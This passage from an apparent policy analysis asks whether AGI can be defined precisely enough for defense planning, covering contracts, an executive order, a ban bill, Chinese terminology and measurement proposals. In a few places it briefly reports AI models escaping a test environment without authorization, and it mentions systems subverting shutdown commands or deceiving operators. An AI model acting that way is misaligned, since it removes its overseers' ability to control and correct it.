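Section 1535 calls for a study, but OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a major investor, made Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had attained AGI. According to OpenAI's account of its structure, its board would decide when that had happened, and Microsoft's license covered only technology from before that point. Microsoft could therefore lose access to later systems because of a decision by OpenAI's board. The definition in OpenAI's charter would have left the two companies much room to disagree about whether a system qualified.

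The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed in 2023 on a different test, which defined AGI as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

Accountants can measure profit, so this test comes closer to an operational definition than anything in the Rounds bill. It would still be a bad threshold for defense planning, because one company could earn the money by selling an unremarkable chatbot to a billion people while another lost money on a model that could break into military networks. The test did suit its purpose of settling when an investor had received enough.

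In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Such a declaration would now matter less, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. In April 2026 the companies revised the deal again so that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030 regardless of its technological progress. Those payments therefore no longer depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era that September.

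Two companies with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake thus ended up relying on calendar dates, which is decent evidence for the critics. But their expert panel is evidence against the critics' view. A contract can work with a vague term if it names someone to apply it, and courts routinely decide whether a party made "reasonable efforts". A government could also appoint a panel on AGI, but the panel would need access to unreleased models, and officials might have to respond to a dangerous model before the experts finished deliberating.

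### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

The Trump administration has created a different problem by applying a term for a hypothetical kind of AI to all AI. On September 29, 2026, the president signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

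Trump had pitched the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). "Super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation.

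The order defines the new term using the definition of AI already in US law, which covers any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for goals that people set. Spam filters and programs that play Go both qualify. This definition is far easier to apply than the one in the Rounds bill, because an official can tell in almost every case whether a system meets it. But it covers so much that a planner would learn almost nothing from knowing that a rival has "Super Intelligence".

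The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact. *The government stops saying AI* (2026), published by Inside the Suits, a website that tracks public promises, puts the deadline at November 28. In early December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the borrowed definition as the term's official meaning.

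Until Congress changes the law, people who deal with the government have to work with two sets of terms. Dickey warns in *AI by any other name?* that the terms may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in every legal or operational context. Agencies are already mixing them. Giella found a State Department page that calls a supply chain agreement the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for a leading model that had reached or nearly reached "the high bar of super intelligence".

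The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in November, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The head of that office sits on the steering committee that Congress ordered. Because the renaming covers reports, the committee may have to write "Super Intelligence" when it means ordinary AI, while also answering questions about AGI.

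The name has so far had less effect on what companies must do. On the day of the order, the administration unveiled a voluntary agreement with industry, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance presented it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to Stanciuc, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it alongside Trump.

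Reuters reported in December that, to carry out the Accord, six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor without defining superintelligence.

Trump also formed a Super Intelligence Force under four officials, including the Pentagon's research chief. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but it adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The research chief is also listed as a member of the steering committee. The same person may therefore sit on both the committee, which plans for AGI, and the force, whose title covers all AI, including spam filters, if read literally under the order.

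### A bill to ban superintelligence

Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed outlawing superintelligence. Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had rules in place, as ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported. Congress has not passed the bill.

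*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary by Sanders and Casar, gives two definitions of the banned systems, the first of which covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in a broad range of areas, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Rounds had used nearly the same words for AGI, but he wanted the Pentagon to plan for adopting such systems, whereas Sanders and Casar would make developing one a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

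Vagueness matters much more in a criminal law than in a request for a report, because developers need to know in advance what they may build. "A broad range" is also looser than "most", since a system could match people in many areas while doing worse in most. In November the magazine Reason argued that the ban would criminalize today's AI. That reading is plausible for Astra, which does advanced mathematics and writes software. A defense lawyer could point to Astra's poor results on long office tasks, and the definition includes no method for weighing those results against its strengths.

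The second definition covers AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". It describes a specific harm instead of a general level of ability, so officials have a better idea of what to look for. But nobody could safely test for the full ability, so evaluators would have to infer the danger from smaller abilities.

Reason reports that the bill also bans systems with listed "precursor" traits. Officials can test for these traits if each is specific enough. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and the sponsors' summary mentions two, subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorized cyberattacks. An evaluator could tell a system to shut down mid-task and record whether it shuts down. Prosecutors would find that result much easier to present than an argument about human cognitive performance, and they could present it without using the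 word "superintelligence".

### One Chinese term with two meanings

Under Section 1535, the steering committee is to assess "any pursuit or development" of AGI by America's adversaries. For China, the answer depends partly on translation, because the term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI".

Suppose a Chinese ministry announces that it will speed up work on *tongyong rengong zhineng* by 2030. If an American translator writes "AGI", the threat assessment describes a rival racing to build machines as capable as people. Readers may conclude that the United States needs a crash program like the one the US-China commission recommended, and intelligence agencies may start looking for secret data centers. If the translator writes "general-purpose AI", the announcement describes an industrial policy for putting adaptable software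 into factories and offices. Analysts would then study adoption rates, and a crash program would look like an overreaction.

Researchers disagree about how central AGI is to China's strategy. In October 2025 Matthew Johnson argued for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy. In an introduction to an English translation of Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), the translator replies that much of Johnson's evidence fits general-purpose AI better. China's August 2025 AI plan sets adoption targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Kyle Chan of RAND found in 2026 that Chinese policy documents rarely mention AGI.

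This evidence favors the modest reading for civilian policy, but it isn't conclusive. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who found little sign of a state-led push for AGI, acknowledged that he couldn't see into China's defense sector. Some Chinese companies also state openly that AGI is their goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI."

Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who teach at China's National Defense University, published an article on AGI in the military's official newspaper in January 2025. Hu held the rank of major general and led the design of the Chinese military's first large-scale computer wargaming system. The article spells out the Chinese term once and then uses the English letters "AGI", from which the translator infers that Rong and Hu don't mean general-purpose AI. They argue that AGI could give an advantage to whichever side strikes first,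 ask whether people could control it, and urge readers to guard against an enemy's "AGI surprise strike".

A single article is weak evidence of a military program. The translator found no follow-up and says later Chinese military writing turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models. Still, an analyst who assumed the Chinese term always meant general-purpose AI could have missed two senior military academics discussing the use of AGI in a surprise attack.

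Even a correct translation leaves some doubt about which machines they had in mind. The newspaper's introductory note describes AGI as intelligence on par with that of humans, which suggests a technology that did not exist yet. Later, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* calls large language models "a representative form of AGI", and the Chinese military already had those.

Chinese analysts now have a similar problem with American documents. The US government says on its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* that the country is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it. A translator in Beijing who knows how AI researchers use the term could reasonably report that Washington has committed itself to building machines far more capable than people. A translator who has read the executive order would instead report that Washington is continuing its years-long effort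 to lead in AI.

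## Can AGI be defined precisely enough to measure?

Senator Rounds's bill defined AGI in one phrase and included no test for it. Researchers have tried much harder to make AGI measurable. Since 2023 they have proposed a scale, a score out of 100, a months-long search for weak points and a physics problem. Each partly answers the complaint that the term has no operational meaning. A planner also needs a measurement that can trigger action, guide spending, direct intelligence collection and be used to check the plan afterwards.

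### Google DeepMind's scale and its missing tasks

Morris and colleagues based their levels of AGI on six principles, some of which suit defense planning well. One is to judge a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Threat assessments have to work this way, because a government that waits for a rival to deploy a new weapon has no time left to prepare.

The scale also links levels to risks. Morris and colleagues thought harm below the expert level would come mainly from people misusing AI. They expected large job losses at the expert level and most of the extreme dangers, such as a system deceiving its operators, at the exceptional and superhuman levels. A government could use this sequence to decide what to prepare for first.

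The OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in July 2026 don't fit the sequence well, because they acted without authorization while probably still well below the expert level. Even GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, matched professionals on only about a fifth of freelance projects. A system's level is the minimum performance it reaches across most tasks, so a system with a modest rating can still be superhuman at a few dangerous ones. Morris and colleagues warned that a system might acquire strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning, but a system's level doesn't show which skill came first.

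They left the choice of tasks to future work and didn't settle how many a system must pass or whether any are compulsory. In one place they require a given performance on "most" tasks, and in another they expect the pass mark to be "a very high percentage". A system that matches the median skilled adult on 70 tasks out of 100 is competent AGI by the first standard and probably not by the second. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) relays Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's criticism that the scale treats every system as either narrow or general. They prefer five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

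In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included several of the same researchers, filled in part of what was missing. They list ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic, such as perception, memory, attention and reasoning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. For each faculty, an evaluator gives the AI system a range of unpublished tasks, then gives the same tasks under the same conditions to a large sample of people. The resulting profile shows what percentage of those people the system beat on each faculty. The team wants an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results.

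The group that AI is compared with has changed since 2023, which matters for security. Morris and colleagues compared AI with adults who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues compare it with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished high school. If 3 percent of adults can program, a system could beat 97 percent of the sample at programming yet be no better than the weakest programmers in it. A government worried about its networks would need to compare the system with professional hackers.

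Burnell and colleagues also chose to test a system together with its built-in tools. This is the right choice for a threat assessment because an attacker will use whatever tools are available, though it makes the source of an ability harder to identify. They concede that few good tests exist yet for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). A cognitive profile also leaves out what a system tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. Anyone deploying a system would still have to test it on the actual job.

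### One number for ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, goes further and produces a total score. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, who warns of catastrophic risks from AI, and Gary Marcus, a longtime skeptic of large language models. Their agreement counts in the definition's favor because they disagree about so much else.

They took their ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on ability tests and which guides the design of most major intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 is AGI. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the percentages a system earns on the ten abilities, the formula is a plain average:

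AGI score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀) / 10

For GPT-5 this gives (90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57. The table shows the published points for two real models beside two invented systems, Adviser and Observer, which both score 60.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Adviser | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
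| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **60** | **60** |

Adviser reasons superbly about technical questions, but it remembers nothing between sessions and can barely process images or sound. The main danger is a person who consults it, such as a hacker who asks it to find the flaw in a program. A government would want the company to screen customers and watch for suspicious requests, and software makers to fix flaws faster.

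Observer is weak at mathematics but sees, hears and remembers well. A spy agency could have it listen to a ministry's phone calls for months, learn who trusts whom, and then imitate a familiar voice. The defenses are secure phones and staff who check a caller's identity, and faster software repairs would do little good. A plan triggered by a score of 60 would take effect for both systems but would not specify which defenses to buy.

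The profile is more useful than the total, but it still leaves a lot of guesswork. *A Definition of AGI* covers what well-educated people can typically do and deliberately leaves out specialist know-how, so it doesn't measure whether a system can break into a defended network. Its scores are also capped. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in 2025, and a system able to prove the Unique Games Conjecture would get the same ten. A government whose codes depend on hard mathematics would care about the difference between those two systems, but the score doesn't measure it.

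The equal weights are another weak point. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system scoring 90 percent on speed and zero on storing memories gets nine points toward general intelligence, although it can't retain anything new. The total also depends heavily on the weights. GPT-5's score would drop from 57 to about 51 if memory storage counted for 20 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80, and would rise to about 62 if mathematics got the 20 points instead. A budget rule that released money at a score of 60 would therefore depend on a choice of weights that has nothing to do with any threat.

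*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and it varies how much a weakness lowers the total score. A strict version is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten percentages together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the score zero. Observer would score about 58 and Adviser would score zero. This may be a better measure of generality, but it is a worse warning of danger, because a score of zero makes Adviser look harmless even though it can find flaws in software.

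A composite score lets an official compare models from different years by one standard and see, for example, that GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4. The breakdown is more useful, because it shows that none of those points came from storing memories. An analyst following a rival's laboratories would therefore know to look for research that lets a model keep learning after its training ends. The score still needs careful interpretation. Developers partly make up for the missing memory by letting a model reread huge amounts of text. *A Definition of AGI* treats such workarounds as masking a weakness, but a workaround that lasted until the end of an operation would be enough for an attacker.

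Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that the total score can mislead, and they recommend publishing the full profile with it. They also define several kinds of AI separately from AGI. "Pandemic AI" could create new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, "Cyberwarfare AI" could run complex campaigns against critical infrastructure, and "Recursive AI" could carry out the whole of AI research without people. They say strategically relevant kinds of AI like these might arrive before or after AGI. This view, from the people who have defined AGI most precisely, supports the critics' second claim, that AGI doesn't mark the point where the dangers begin.

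### Minimal AGI and the 1911 test

Shane Legg of Google DeepMind uses a less demanding definition. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would also cover exceptional achievements, such as composing symphonies or developing new scientific theories, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. Digg reported in November 2026 that he had raised his estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65 percent.

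His test has two stages. The system first has to pass a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system then spend months looking for an ordinary task it can't do. If they find none, the system counts as minimal AGI.

The second stage improves on a fixed exam because a developer can't train a system on questions that nobody has thought of yet. A single ordinary task that the system reliably fails is enough to rule out AGI, but a pass is less certain because it depends on how many testers there were and how hard they looked.

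A planner would find the test slow, because the results come months after the system exists. The test is also strict about the wrong abilities. A system that could disable a power grid but couldn't manage a small shop would fail, so officials waiting for minimal AGI would have no reason to act. Testers also need full access to the system. An American company might grant the US government that access, but a Chinese company would not.

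Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, has a more demanding standard. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Developers would train a model on nothing written after 1911 and ask it for a better theory of gravity. The year is a clever choice because most of what Einstein's theory required was already known. Physicists had special relativity, mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain. Physicists could check whether the model's equations matched Einstein's and accounted for the extra shift in Mercury's orbit.

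A misdated book, a modern preface or a question that mentioned curved space might give the answer away. A failure might only show that the model had too little training data, since the surviving text from before 1912 is a small fraction of what a modern model learns from. Nobody can give the test to Astra, because its training data includes many explanations of general relativity. The test therefore measures a method of building AI, using a model made for the purpose, rather than any system a government might face.

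An unsolved problem has no answer to leak, so AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is strong evidence of originality. However, people had already stated the conjecture, whereas Einstein had to work out what his theory should look like. Originality like Einstein's would matter for the "wonder weapons" that Jim Mitre described to the Senate, but it isn't necessary for breaking into a hospital's computers.

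Legg and Hassabis have since helped set another standard. They are two of the three directors of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI that Google DeepMind launched in September 2026. Its opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. The essay says current systems still fail at some basic tasks, and Legg said it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived. Google DeepMind's safety plan, by contrast, concerns systems at the 99th percentile on most tasks, rather than systems with all human cognitive capabilities.

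| Definition | Trigger an action | Guide spending | Direct intelligence collection | Allow a later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Not until someone chooses the tasks and pass mark | Loosely, through the risks at each level | Hardly | Not yet |
| Burnell and colleagues' profile | No agreed cutoff | Shows where better tests are needed | Yes, for systems that evaluators can test | Yes, with outside audits |
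| Ten-ability score | Only with arbitrary weights | Overall trend only | Points to long-term memory | Yes, though graders may differ |
| Minimal AGI | Yes, but months late | Hardly | Not without full access | Yes |
| 1911 test | Too rare an event | No | No | Yes, if nothing leaked |

The definitions do best in the last column, which partly answers the charge of ambiguity, and worst in the first. Precision hasn't produced agreement either, because the researchers are measuring different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares Google DeepMind's levels, the ten-ability score and François Chollet's tests of learning, and concludes that each measures a different quantity. It adds that anyone adopting a definition should ask who wrote it, who profits from a particular verdict, and who may certify or revise it. Google DeepMind builds the kind of system that its researchers'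 scale would rate, so a government using that scale would want someone else to do the rating.

*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) tries to help with the third column by sorting AGI by who builds it. "Low" AGI is a commercial product, and "high" AGI is a state's instrument for intelligence or war. Analysts can sometimes learn who funds a system they can't test, so the distinction might help them decide whom to watch. It does not show how capable the system is, and Max accepts that state programs absorb commercial advances through hiring, reverse engineering and espionage.

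### Three descriptions from one roundtable

Security specialists have instead started with what they fear. On September 18, 2025, about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. The hosts were the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group founded by Manhattan Project veterans, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI and helped pay for the event. The Federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarizes the discussion without naming the speakers.

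The speakers offered three descriptions of AGI. One called it general mental labor that can grow as far as computing power allows, like having "millions of programmers". Another spoke of "deception machines" that would keep governments and militaries in a permanent "fog of war". A third described a system that could "automate the process of automation" by greatly speeding up AI research.

The speakers treated these as complementary, but each leads to a different plan. If AGI means unlimited programmers, intelligence agencies should count a rival's chips and power plants, because those determine how many copies of the system it can run. If it means deception, the money should go into secure communications and ways of checking what is true. If it means automated AI research, the most important evidence is how much of the research inside a few companies is done by their own models. A system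 could easily fit only one of these descriptions, for example by being excellent at programming but poor at deception.

Participants broadly agreed that confusion over the term makes risks harder to assess, and that scores on exams such as the law school admission test are a poor measure of strategic danger. The Federation of American Scientists then proposed that agencies write their own definitions around three thresholds: the ability to automate significant portions of research and development, to operate autonomously over long periods, and to contribute meaningfully to military or strategic decisions. Agencies would pair these thresholds with observable signposts (usually called indicators in this field). The federation doesn't claim that every participant endorsed its proposal.

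For planning purposes, the proposal replaces the term AGI. Participants in the discussion wanted to define AGI by its underlying capabilities, but the written proposal refers only to "advanced AI". The federation also concludes that the risks don't depend on a single milestone such as AGI. A defender of the term could reply that the thresholds spell out what people meant by AGI all along. But a definition would then have to specify whether a system must cross one threshold or all three, and an official responding to automated weapons research would not need the answer. The proposal resembles Helen Toner's advice to name the development one is worried about.

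The replacement isn't precise enough to measure yet, because "significant", "long" and "meaningfully" are no more exact than "most cognitive tasks". They are easier to make exact, though, and long autonomous operation is the easiest. A background paper for the roundtable reported that leading systems could complete, half the time, software tasks that take people just over two hours, and that this length was doubling every seven months. Two doublings would bring it to eight hours, a full working day, around November 2026. Huxiu's figure for GPT-6 in September was already 12 hours. If the two figures come from comparable tests, progress was faster than forecast, and an agency that had chosen eight hours as its threshold would know that AI had crossed it. The agency would also have to specify a success rate, because GPT-6 falls far short of eight hours when it has to succeed 80 percent of the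 time.

Automated research is harder to measure. An AI might write nearly all of a laboratory's code while people still choose every experiment, so an agency would have to decide whether to count code, working hours or discoveries. AI's share of each would reach a given percentage at a different time.

Military decisions are the hardest of the three to measure. A chatbot that summarizes intelligence reports for a general arguably contributes already, and how much depends on the general's trust as well as the chatbot's ability. A weak system could greatly influence a careless staff. The threshold would be more useful if it were based on a specific task, such as planning a brigade's resupply in an exercise, and on how often experienced officers accepted the AI's plan unchanged.

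## Can a vague concept still be worth planning around?

Some analysts grant that nobody can define AGI but still want governments to plan for it. CNAS's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concedes that "no one knows how to define what AGI is", whether it is possible, or whether people could control or survive it, but argues that policymakers should still take precautions while they can. CNAS also published *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* in 2025, so people who write for the same think tank disagree on the question.

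The commentary still gives a working definition of AGI as AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above the level of human experts. The main risk it describes is that such a system could modify its own algorithms, improve faster and faster, and become superintelligent before anyone noticed. A government that waited for an agreed definition before planning might get one too late.

This argument works like insurance. Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would cost *L*, and a program costing *C* would prevent a share *r* of that loss. The program is worth buying if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. With invented numbers, a $10 billion program that would prevent a tenth of a $5 trillion loss is worth buying if the disaster has more than a 2 percent chance.

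This calculation works without a definition of AGI, as long as *p* is the probability of a specific disaster, such as a cyberattack that shuts down the power grid for months. The probability of "AGI" is unsuitable because it could be almost any number, depending on the definition.

The calculation also depends on the program working when the disaster comes. Some programs work without any warning. Spare transformers, for example, help a damaged grid recover whether the attacker used AGI, an ordinary chatbot or no AI at all. Measures like this are line-independent, meaning that they are useful whenever and however advanced AI arrives, so a vague definition of AGI does them little harm. Vagueness can ruin line-dependent measures, which work only if someone recognizes that an AI system has crossed a line. An extreme example is a promise to bomb a rival's data center just before it produces AGI.

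### RAND's case for resilience

RAND's writing on AGI relies mostly on measures that don't depend on where the line for AGI is drawn. Mitre and Predd, who called that threshold potentially unknowable, expect increasingly advanced AI to transform economies and militaries whether companies cross it "today or tomorrow". RAND's *Research and Commentary* page also summarizes an argument for starting early, that AGI planners won't have the time to adapt that nuclear strategists had. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, and theories of deterrence took longer than that to mature. If AGI leaves less time, people have to think through their response beforehand, while they still disagree about what they are preparing for.

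In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) consider an all-out race to AGI dangerous in itself, because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. (This is Karl Mueller of RAND, not Milton Mueller, who calls AGI an illusion.) They would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, so that the country avoids disaster "regardless of the course it takes". They don't propose to win the race or slow it.

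The idea comes from the Cold War, when each superpower made sure that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack, so neither could gain much by striking first. Similarly, however capable AI is, a rival has less reason to attack American data centers if they are dispersed, well defended and backed up elsewhere.

*ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous blog post, says the strategy defines AGI as advanced AI that can do many important tasks at or above human level and may be able to improve itself. The post criticizes the strategy for including no threshold and no indicators of the transition. It is a weak source, but even if it is right, the omission does little harm to the plan for data centers, which doesn't depend on anyone recognizing when AGI arrives.

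The post makes a better point about intelligence. It says Frelinger and Mueller doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet propose a National Intelligence Center for AI that would spot destabilizing military uses early. Both tasks depend on noticing something in time, and software leaves fewer visible traces than missile silos or uranium plants. Still, military uses are easier to spot. An analyst can write down in advance what an AI system for finding submarines would have to do, and a navy would probably have to test one at sea, whereas nobody has described AGI in a way that lets an analyst know what to look for.

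The vague term makes even resilience hard to budget for. The strategy reportedly describes resilience as relatively cheap, but it includes dispersed facilities, spare capacity and two new agencies, and how much of this to buy depends on the attack. Protecting a data center from a few skilled hackers costs far less than protecting it from a million AI agents that are each as good as one of those hackers, and "human-level AI" could refer to either threat. Planners can start resilience measures without deciding when AI counts as human-level, but they need a description of the threat before they can set a budget.

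In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Mazarr also recommends resilience, but mainly because he doubts there will be any single moment to prepare for. He describes superintelligence as AI that performs thousands of functions as well as humans or, in some cases, dramatically better. He expects it to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Even a brilliant AI's discoveries would take time to have an effect, because scientists would have to validate them and factories would have to make the products.

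Mazarr expects a growing series of separate dangers rather than one great shift in power. His examples include a terrorist who invents a pathogen with AI's help, an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure, and a model that causes harm on its own. The OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in July 2026 were a mild case of the third.

He recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs. He also wants Washington to improve its intelligence on AI, keep investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind, and prepare society to recover from attacks and work with damaged systems. Only "decisively behind" resembles a threshold, and it refers to the gap between two countries, which analysts can measure without deciding whether either has AGI.

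Other RAND papers take the same approach. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six model strategies, then identifies several "no-regret steps" a government could start with. Another RAND paper describes competition over AI as five simultaneous races and argues that resilience could help a country in all of them.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for something both sides of a polarized debate could accept. Fudan University's Chinese summary of the paper, also titled *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), describes one camp as insisting on rapid progress and the other as seeing AI as a threat to human existence. Predd and his co-authors name two things people need to benefit from AI: a way of living with it in which humans "retain meaningful agency",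 and enough stability among rival powers for people to build that way of living.

Neither condition mentions a level of AI, so two officials can accept both without agreeing on what AGI is. But the conditions are still too general to be a plan. Budget staff can't price "meaningful agency", and an auditor couldn't tell whether a government had protected it.

### How players responded to a claim of AGI

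RAND's center for AGI hopes to move past arguments over definitions, but its games show how hard that is. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which players meet under a simulated national security adviser and recommend a course of action to the president.

In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company says represents AGI.

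The players soon had to judge whether the technical claims were true. China's 12-month schedule rested on an assumption about how close AGI was, and the American company based its request for help on its own test. Players also argued over what was holding AI companies back. They often favored more investment and looser energy regulation, and some saw a case for giving the companies sensitive or even classified data.

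The players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

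The six discussions were uncontrolled, and some players may have favored a definition because it suited views they already held. Still, people who had read the same intelligence reports recommended opposite policies, partly because they meant different things by "AGI". This counts against the view that planners can leave the definition until later.

The players agreed more about what the government should do beforehand. They wanted officials who understood the most advanced AI at home and abroad, and an established way for the government to work with the companies that build it. Both would have been useful when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. An official with good access to the model could have learned its strengths and weaknesses and ignored the talk of an AGI era.

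*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026), a later report in the same series, covers 26 games about an economic shock caused by AI. Players listed the capabilities and plans they thought a government would need before such a shock. Although the series is called "Day After AGI", officials could watch for this danger in figures on unemployment, wages and tax receipts, which would show mass layoffs whether or not the software that caused them matched a human expert.

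### Nine recommendations from CNAS

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, is the most detailed attempt to plan for AGI specifically. It defines AGI as AI that can perform at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes supposes that AGI exists or is imminent and works out what would follow for the United States and China. He doesn't forecast whether or when it will arrive.

Planners can legitimately get around the problem of definition by working from a supposition. They don't have to prove that an enemy will close a particular strait before asking what would happen if it did. Stokes also doesn't assume that whoever has AGI wins. A country would have to turn the technology into wealth, military strength or influence at a reasonable cost, and he thinks this could sometimes fail.

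The difficulty is in deciding whether the hypothetical situation has arrived. Stokes divides the future into four successive phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it alone, and both have it. He acknowledges that the phases might blur together if AGI's arrival is "neither discrete nor observable". This possibility affects some of his nine recommendations much more than others.

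| Recommendation | Does someone have to recognize AGI? |
|---|---|
| Balance near-term and long-term investments in AI | No |
| Keep American resources and technology from helping China's AI | No |
| Open diplomatic channels on AI with allies and China | No |
| Track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds | No, but someone has to choose the thresholds |
| Hold an exercise on when and how to stop China from building AGI | Not for the exercise, but yes for the intervention |
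| Prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first | Not to prepare, and perhaps not to steal |
| Limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure | No |
| Offer other countries alternatives compatible with democracy | No |
| Cushion AGI's effects on society | No, if job losses start the payments |

Most of the items on the list would make sense to someone who had never heard of AGI. Theft depends less on the threshold for AGI than it seems to, because a Chinese system that found flaws in American software would be worth copying whether or not anyone called it AGI.

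Intervention is the exception, and it drew most of the attention. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that Stokes discusses sabotage by infiltrators, cyberattacks and the bombing of data centers. Wilkins is wrong to write that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable. Stokes only supposes it for the sake of argument, though a president who ordered an attack would be treating it as more than a supposition.

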